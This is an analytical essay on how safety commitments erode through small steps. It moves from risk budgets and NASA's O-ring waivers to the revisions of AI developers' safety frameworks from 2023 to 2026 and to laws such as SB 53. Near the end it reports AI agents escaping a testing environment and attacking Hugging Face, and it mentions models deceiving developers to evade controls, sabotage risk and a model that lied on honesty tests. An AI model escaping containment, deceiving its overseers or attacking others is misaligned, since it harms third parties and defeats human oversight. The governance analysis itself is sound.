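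He compares this to a game. Someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000, and each day you may stop or stay in. Staying in on day n earns you $10,000 if the number is higher than n, and costs you $100 if it isn't. Because the loss is so small, you should clearly stay in until you first lose. If the loss were $5 million, you should stop at around day 500, even though you would have no sign that the number was near. Budolfson's advice is good for someone who can feel that he has gone slightly too far and loses little by it, but when there is a risk of disaster, the disaster may be the first clear sign of having gone too far.

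His point about learning still matters, and a bounded horizon can allow for it. The first stretch can be short, and people can then use what they have learned to decide whether to allow another, as long as they still compare the result with the original state.

### Limits on total risk

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. He chose this limit to match the everyday risks that people normally accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his recommendation as an example of how societies have answered the question "How safe is safe enough?". Starr also thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risks and leave others to decide how much risk to accept.

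Suppose an accident at a plant would have a 1 in 10 chance of killing any given neighbour. Under Starr's limit, the yearly chance of an accident can be at most 1 in 1,000. If it is now 1 in 2,000, the managers may let it double, whether in one step or fifty.

Engineers can use a limit on total risk to work out how reliable a single safeguard must be. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale of *safety integrity levels*, which grade a safeguard by how often it fails when it is needed. At level 3, it fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times, and at level 4, between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. Suppose a plant needs its last safeguard once a year, and its limit is one accident in 5,000 years. A level 3 safeguard that fails once in 5,000 times is good enough. If the managers then relax something else, so that the plant needs the safeguard ten times a year, the safeguard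 may fail only once in 50,000 times, which requires level 4. Each relaxation makes the next one harder to justify under a limit on total risk, but not under a test of the latest change alone.

A fixed limit does little to protect a system that starts far below it. If the plant's yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, its managers can let the risk grow a hundredfold before they reach the limit. To prevent this, they would need a second limit, measured from the plant's original state.

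The unit of a risk limit matters too. Starr's figure limits the risk to each person, so it doesn't distinguish between scattered deaths and a catastrophe. An accident that kills a million people once in 10,000 years exposes each of them to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. Engineers therefore also consider *societal risk*, the probability of an event with many deaths. Similarly, the American aviation standard allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. At that rate, an industry that flies 100 million hours a year can expect one such failure in ten years, and one that flies ten times as much can expect one every year.

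### Budgets that start again

A *risk budget* sets the total risk that a series of changes may add. With a budget of 2 percentage points, the managers who proposed fifty changes of 0.2 points each could have made only ten. But if the safety office grants a new budget of 2 points every January, the managers can make ten changes a year and finish all fifty in five years.

The self-torturer can make the same mistake. After stopping at 50, he might treat the stretch from 50 to 100 as a new decision. It looks as good as the first stretch did, and if he keeps deciding this way, he reaches 1000 after twenty stretches. Grouping the steps has then only replaced a thousand small steps with twenty large ones.

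Resetting the allowance each year makes more sense for risks that end within the year. If a plant runs for a day while staff repair its alarm, the danger ends when the alarm works again. A permanent change, such as removing the alarm, adds risk in later years too, so it should still count after the reset. Even temporary risks add up, so a plant that uses a 2% allowance every year has about an 18% chance of an accident over ten years.

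White holds that if advancing would be reasonable under a short plan but not under a longer one, the self-torturer should follow the longer plan, as long as he knew enough at the start to make it. By that standard, a new yearly budget can't justify a step that would exceed a sensible five-year total.

### Permissions that expire

A safety office can also approve a relaxation for a fixed period, after which the safeguard returns unless someone makes a successful case for renewal. A permanent relaxation, by contrast, continues until someone objects.

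Renewal can become a formality, as NASA's waivers of its O-ring launch constraint did. Suppose a relaxation has become dangerous, and a fresh yearly review has a 40% chance of discovering this. If reviewers start afresh every year, the relaxation has only an 8% chance of surviving five reviews. If they do so only in the first year and then copy that year's answer, its chance of surviving all five rises to 60%.

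Even careful reviewers can go wrong if the period they consider is too short. Suppose a plant saves 10 a year by running without a safeguard but expects to lose 15 a year in extra accidents, so it is 5 worse off each year. Its managers have dismantled the equipment, and putting it back would cost 40. A reviewer who considers only the coming year will renew the permission, because losing 5 is better than paying 40. After ten renewals, the plant has lost 50. The reviewer should have compared the cost of restoring the safeguard with the losses over the plant's remaining life. Better still, the office could grant temporary permission only for changes that are cheap to reverse, and require managers to keep the equipment in working order.

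### Reviews that go back to the start

In a *cumulative review*, people judge all the steps since the start together. The timing of the review matters when they can't undo the steps. If the self-torturer reviews his position only when he reaches 100, he will find that he prefers 0 but can't go back.

He should review each stretch before he starts it. At 0 he asks whether he would rather stop at 50 than at 0. He would, so he goes ahead. At 50 he asks whether he would rather stop at 100 than at either 50 or 0. He prefers 100 to 50 but not to 0, so he stays at 50. White takes from Carlson the device of considering only every fiftieth setting, and these reviews turn it into a procedure a safety board could follow.

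Wide intervals sacrifice some gains. If the self-torturer would accept settings up to 70 apart, his best stopping point is 70, but if he reviews only at every fiftieth setting, he stops at 50 and gives up $200,000. Shorter intervals would let him stop closer to 70 but would make the stretches harder to tell apart.

### Risks that are hard to add up

All these arrangements depend on someone being able to measure the total risk. Adding up separate estimates isn't enough when safeguards back each other up. In the earlier example based on Bhopal, adding them up would put the yearly chance of disaster with all three safeguards removed at about 1 in 3,600, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The office has to assess the plant as it will be after the change, taking into account everything else that is already missing.

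Budgeting by the likeliest figure also overlooks rare but large errors. Suppose each of ten changes will probably add 0.2 points of risk, but has a 5% chance of adding 5 points. There is then a 40% chance that at least one of the ten adds 5 points, more than twice a 2-point budget. If the office counts each change at its average of 0.44 points instead, the budget has room for only four changes.

When nobody can give even a rough average, the office can limit the number of steps, for example by allowing at most one major safeguard to be out of action at a time. This rule is crude because it treats a vital safeguard and a nearly useless one alike, and managers may argue about what counts as major. But nobody has to estimate the chance of a disaster to apply it. At Bhopal, the refrigeration was already off when the flare went out of action, so the plant would have broken such a rule about three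 months before the gas escaped.

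## How AI developers' safety frameworks changed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, many AI developers have tried to bind themselves in advance by publishing safety frameworks. Committing early helps because the developer has not yet built a dangerous model and has no finished product waiting for approval. But the developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules, and for most of this period it risked little more than bad publicity if it broke them.

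Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow, because Anthropic keeps the old versions online. Anthropic issued nine between September 2023 and July 2026.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It rated its own models at the time ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would pause training, delay releases, or both if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

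Some of the details made a pause more realistic. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, which reduces what a company gains by breaking its word. It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to give a warning slightly below the dangerous level of ability, and aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. With that margin, a model that narrowly avoided a warning could have its effective compute increased fourfold before the next test and remain below the dangerous level.

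Anthropic also refused to consider rivals' language models when deciding whether one of its own could move down a level, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. A model could move down if defences against biological weapons improved or if dangerous information became easier to find from other sources.

The policy had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. A competitor releasing a better chatbot would not have been enough to invoke the clause. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and publish its reasons as far as possible.

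When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomes British government proposals for such policies, calls this pause perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's policy. It was the weakest kind of commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy with its board's approval after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Any force the commitment had came from how publicly Anthropic made it.

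### Small changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the pause. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security and could not yet provide that security, it would not train another model that was equally or more capable. The policy became stricter in one respect, because Anthropic would now treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This rule addresses the risk that a company might avoid finding out whether its model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, it led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed protection.

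The same version greatly widened the escape clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The clause no longer required an imminent catastrophe or a reason to think that Anthropic's AI could help prevent one.

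To judge whether a model could help someone make weapons, Anthropic still compared what an attacker could do using the model with what the attacker could do using the online resources available in 2023. A rival's model could therefore affect what Anthropic had to do about a dangerous model, but not whether Anthropic's model counted as dangerous.

A company is likely to be able to invoke a clause like this sooner or later. If it has five serious rivals, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of crossing a threshold without good safeguards, the chance that at least one will do so is 67%. Yet Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and left it out of its published list of the version's most notable changes, so anyone relying on that list would have missed the most important loosening before 2026.

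Other changes followed Anthropic's review of its first year. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the original text. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in response it extended the interval from three months to six. A three-day delay would normally call for only a few days' grace, but Anthropic had a better argument, which was that frequent deadlines forced its staff to rush tests they could have done more thoroughly. It had also failed to design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It dropped that margin because nobody could yet measure such margins reliably.

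Version 2.0 contained no promise to keep enough money for a pause, and it no longer required the board to approve specific tests in advance. A model with an early ability to operate on its own and copy itself would once have been put at ASL-3, but this ability now led only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought this level of ability needed ASL-3 safeguards. That may well be right, and a company that learns its threshold was too low ought to raise it.

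In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy dropped another of the original promises, to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It moved to them two months later, without having completed the ASL-4 rules that the 2023 policy would have required by then.

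Anthropic published version 2.2 shortly before the ASL-3 standard took effect, in the same month. Until then, ASL-3 security had to protect a model against theft by Anthropic's own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking the public version into answering. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024. The timing makes it look more like Anthropic was fitting the rule to the security it had.

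A sensible reviewer might have accepted the reason for each of these small steps, and would have had to go back to the 2023 text to see how much had changed. NASA's engineers also adjusted their limits after missing them, though Anthropic was adding safeguards while it loosened its promises.

Some of those safeguards probably exist because of the policy. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite, says this took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners to run the same filters. A published goal backed by leadership gave these teams a reason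 to help. This is some evidence that even a weak commitment can work when a company can do what it promised.

### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. As Williams and Freund described, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and began to publish regular reports on risk. It also divided its safety measures into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. This list includes protection against theft by well-resourced states.

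A third document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that Anthropic intends to meet and will grade itself on. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in a game like the one with six developers, where everyone gains if all hold back but each gains by relaxing. If all six start strict and relax only in response to one another, they may stay strict, but if they start lax and each waits for the others to tighten their safeguards, none will.

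The new conditions are also hard to meet. Anthropic must match its competitors' safety measures only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has the danger under control. Suppose there are five such competitors, and all of them have the danger under control. If Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 59% chance of getting it about all five. The other condition, a clear lead, allows a pause only while the lead lasts. Karnofsky says these conditional commitments have little upside or downside and mostly signal what Anthropic intends.

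On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, a model over the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it did not simply avoid the subject, but it removed the threshold just as it was having trouble showing that the model was below it.

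### Which of the reasons were new

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

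Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose. This deserves some credit, because drift usually takes that form and outsiders would have found it much harder to detect than an announced policy change.

Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old policy affected Anthropic's own judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop development for years, with little obvious benefit to anyone. Karnofsky, who worked on such assessments, felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He is describing the motive a company has to avoid a bad test result when its commitment starts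 only after one.

He also thinks Anthropic would achieve little by pausing on its own. Other companies would treat the pause as an opportunity, and because the evidence of danger is ambiguous, people would think Anthropic was deluded instead of becoming alarmed. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause anyway, but he doesn't know how to describe them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

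Asking what people have learned since they made a plan helps to distinguish a good reason for abandoning it from a rationalisation. Competition fails this test because Anthropic had already anticipated it in its 2023 policy, which was meant to resist competitive pressure and in which the company explicitly refused to let other companies' models excuse its own. METR, which tests AI models and developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, had discussed the same problem that year. It suggested that developers could reserve the right to continue if they had tried everything else and their rivals' conduct was unacceptably dangerous. They would then have to tell their staff, their board and the authorities that what they were doing was no longer safe.

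Karnofsky writes that he already doubted anyone could quickly manage to stop state-backed thieves, but thought it better to agree on the goal and work something out later. He also says that the lack of strong regulation was already well known by 2026.

The remaining reason is that the tests are ambiguous and that this affects honest assessment, which Anthropic does seem to have learned from experience. Version 2.0 already had a rule for ambiguity, which was to assume the worst, and Anthropic followed it in 2025 without an unreasonable burden. Ambiguity therefore justifies giving up the pause only if the next set of safeguards is out of reach, so that assuming the worst means stopping for a long time, and if stopping would do no good. The case depends on Karnofsky's judgement about what one company could achieve by pausing alone. He may be correct, but a company that would lose a great deal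 by pausing is poorly placed to make that judgement.

This was predictable, because the penalty for changing the policy was smaller than the gain. Anthropic publishes every version, so other people were certain to notice the change, and Karnofsky found the policy hard to revise and spent about a year on it. But a developer that stops for years could lose most of its business, and avoiding that loss was always going to matter more than avoiding embarrassment.

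### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke a promise other people had relied on. He agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before the time came to pause. But he thinks the change will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another, and he worries that Anthropic could now excuse almost any risk by pointing to worse competitors.

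He also points out that version 3.0 permits more than the old escape clause did. That clause applied only if another developer had already passed the threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to reach it.

Defenders of the change reply, correctly, that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its staff gave the impression of a firmer commitment. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were, and did not mean that they would never change. Karnofsky never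 saw the policy as that kind of commitment, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for others having seen it that way.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. These views are consistent. Companies nearly always have a good excuse, so if people waive the penalty whenever there is one, developers will expect little penalty for breaking their next promise. But Karnofsky worries that if every revision brings an outcry, companies will keep bad rules or make no promises at all. The answer may be to make the penalty depend on how the company behaved, so that one that announces a change early and explains it loses less trust than one that waits until the rule applies.

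Williams and Freund at first viewed the new version negatively but now view it mostly favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also note that the new version did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Still, they think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Anthropic could also have promised more of what it controls, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

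On balance, Anthropic openly broke a public promise with version 3.0. It was also justified in revising the policy to admit what it cannot do alone. But it did not replace the pause with anything an outsider could enforce, which is harder to defend.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. It described the first set of changes as mostly clarifications.

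| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | – | Anthropic states that it may pause in other circumstances too, and would strongly consider it |
| 3.2, 29 April | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | For the most dangerous biological and chemical weapons, a model has to replace a scarce expert, where significant help used to be enough | The same threshold covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, where it used to require far worse |
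| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic has to disclose that it has made each redaction in the public version |

Some of the changes tighten the framework and others loosen it, as one would expect from people trying to improve a document. The most useful is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power, because it lets someone outside management ask for a review. Limiting who sees the full report improves security, but it also leaves fewer people able to object if the public version is misleading.

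In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic counts the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI makes progress dramatically faster. "Dramatically faster" means twice the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and also twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year and would now have slowed to 5, but AI tools bring it back to 10. AI has doubled the pace, but progress would have to reach 20 units a year to meet this test.

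Anthropic has a sensible reason for this. It wants to detect when AI progress begins to speed itself up, and a steady pace doesn't show that. But the same definition also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report, and when its two main promises about competitors apply. Anthropic can postpone all of these by changing that definition. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define, so further changes are likely. Readers can judge them by comparing each new definition with the one in version 3.0 as well as with the one it replaces.

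### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In the post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective.

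OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in some ways. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also promised to stay ahead of the rival on safety, which Anthropic did not. But OpenAI did not commit to pushing for regulation, as Anthropic had, and it judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. OpenAI took this step openly and has to announce any use of the clause, but the step still let a developer that once had to consider only the danger of its own model take a competitor's conduct into account.

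The revision also changed which risks OpenAI looks for. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic similarly removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list in version 3.0 of its framework, without explaining why. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but removing a category ends every commitment attached to it, so it ought to need at least as much explanation as moving a threshold.

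According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), OpenAI had also come to rely more on automated tests, which let it release products faster, though it still used human testing. Automation may be the only way to keep up with frequent releases, but it also means that a company under pressure to move quickly is choosing the quicker test.

Google DeepMind reached a similar position without breaking a promise. Its February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy is closer to this than to its own 2023 version. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, made the risk threshold itself depend on other companies' models. Its highest level of risk applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic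 attack. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model is no longer unique, so the requirement can lapse without anyone editing the text or invoking a clause, which makes it the hardest of these provisions for an outsider to monitor.

Anthropic's example probably had some influence on other developers, toward both stronger and weaker commitments. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks within months. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now copy the weaker commitments and leave out the risk reports. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If every leading developer believes this, each can correctly cite the others as its reason for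 not slowing down.

### Astra, and a threshold that did bind

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is the best evidence against the cynical view of these frameworks. In August, after testing the unreleased model and consulting experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level lower. OpenAI paused some of its work, and in September it designated Astra as Critical and prepared to release it with restricted cyber functions.

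The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model while still developing it. An internal group of advisers assesses the safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision. Management therefore had both a motive to rate Astra only High and the power to do so. It announced the stricter rating while still unsure, applying the same rule of assuming the worst as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

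Karnofsky had written six months earlier that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Astra is only a partial counterexample, since OpenAI paused only some of its work and soon began preparing a release. But it shows that a threshold can interrupt development at a company that is free to change the threshold.

Much of the difference from Anthropic's case may come from how hard the commitment was to keep. A short, partial pause followed by a restricted release is expensive, but a company can survive it. A pause until the company can defend against the world's best-equipped spies could last for years. Anthropic also kept to its policy when that meant building filters, but gave up the part that might have meant stopping indefinitely. A promise enforced mainly by reputation can probably hold when keeping it requires a short pause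 or new filters.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links OpenAI's changes in safety practice to both Astra and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by another unreleased OpenAI model. Critics were already watching, so hiding or explaining away a bad test result would have been riskier than usual. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have acted the same way under less pressure.

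On the same day, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI wrote the original in 2023, well before any model came near these levels, and has just learned things from a real case that it could not have known then. But NASA also rewrote its limits when a damaged O-ring exceeded them. The framework also supports others. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets its legal duties, which described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

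A fair way to judge a rewritten framework is to apply it to Astra as OpenAI understood the model in August. The rewrite is a justified revision if it would still have required OpenAI to stop work while it was unsure, and if it says more precisely which safeguards allow work to continue. If it would have let the same work go on with the same evidence and no better protection, OpenAI has loosened the rule the first time it was hard to follow. The restricted release does not settle this, because restrictions on customers do not address what a model might do inside the company before release.

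## Binding developers by law

A developer that writes its own safety framework can break it or rewrite it. Punishing breaches does little good if the developer can legally change the framework first. US state laws passed so far punish breaches lightly and let developers change their frameworks almost freely. European rules are stricter about both.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards.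 When it releases a new model, it also has to publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework.

New York's RAISE Act reuses most of this wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days.

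The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one accepted way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties apply either way. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its own framework in 2025, but a signatory can't remove manipulation from the Code's list.

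| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| How may it change the framework? | Publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Same as SB 53 | Sends the regulator the new text within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
| Who enforces it? | The state Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
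| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 30-day rule in California and New York makes drift easier to see but doesn't stop it. Under it, Anthropic could still have loosened its policy in the same steps between 2023 and 2026, as long as it explained each one. A developer has to justify only its latest change, and only if that change is "material", so it may never have to justify the total change from its first version. Legislators could fix this by requiring each justification to cover every change since the first version. SB 53 also doesn't specify which version binds a developer that has changed its framework but not yet published the change.

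In Europe, regulators can object to a new version of a developer's safety framework. The AI Office sees the whole framework, including parts the public doesn't, and the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. They can therefore resist gradual loosening, provided that they compare each version with the first one and not just the previous one.

### What a breach costs

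A penalty deters a company only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Even the smallest company that SB 53 covers takes in more than $1 million a day. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. If breaking a rule raised its sales by 1% for a week, it would take in nearly $4 million more, so a fine of $1 million might not deter it even if detection were certain.

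An amendment cut New York's penalties to a tenth of their original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, even $30 million is only about 13 hours of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. That is enough to deter a company from skipping a test to release a model a week early, if detection is likely, but not from avoiding a pause that might last for years.

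SB 53 doesn't define a violation, so a court might count several in one release. Besides the fine, a finding against a company would damage its reputation and help others who want to sue it.

Detecting violations depends heavily on the companies and their staff. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to let anyone check whether it followed its framework. The law protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation. This protection may discourage breaches more than the fine does, because an engineer told to skip a test knows about it long before any official could.

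### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI broke the law by violating its own framework.

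OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and OpenAI was wrong.

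Another problem with OpenAI's reading is that it requires the safeguards only after a model shows long-range autonomy, which, according to Gallagher, the company admits it has no robust way to test for. The company may therefore never have to apply them. When OpenAI was unsure about Astra six months later, it assumed the worst. The same approach would have required the safeguards here.

There is no public sign that the Attorney General, the only official who can enforce SB 53, has acted on the accusation. So nobody with authority has decided whether a developer may rely on an ambiguity in its own framework. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule. It excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover violations of the framework.

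A second, simpler accusation concerns a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The document covers the same four risks as the EU Code, and in it OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, including Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, those assessments don't cover loss of control. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 would require it to publish a summary of the results.

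Clear promises are easier to enforce, which gives companies a reason to avoid making them. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. Anyone could see the discrepancy, but there would have been no limit to compare the result with if xAI had promised only to "consider honesty".

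Anthropic, too, published a separate compliance document just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no required safeguards for each tier. If that is right, a company can keep its detailed promises in a voluntary policy and rewrite them without changing the document that the law enforces. Anthropic made this kind of change when it dropped its pause commitment.

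### The hack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not consider the attack serious enough for SB 53's reporting rule.

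Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. A company can therefore lose control of its models repeatedly without having to report it. A similar threshold would not have required NASA to report O-ring erosion on any flight before *Challenger*, because the erosion had not yet hurt anyone.

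State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked for the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require monitoring for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed that these incidents include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that try to escape a company's internal controls.

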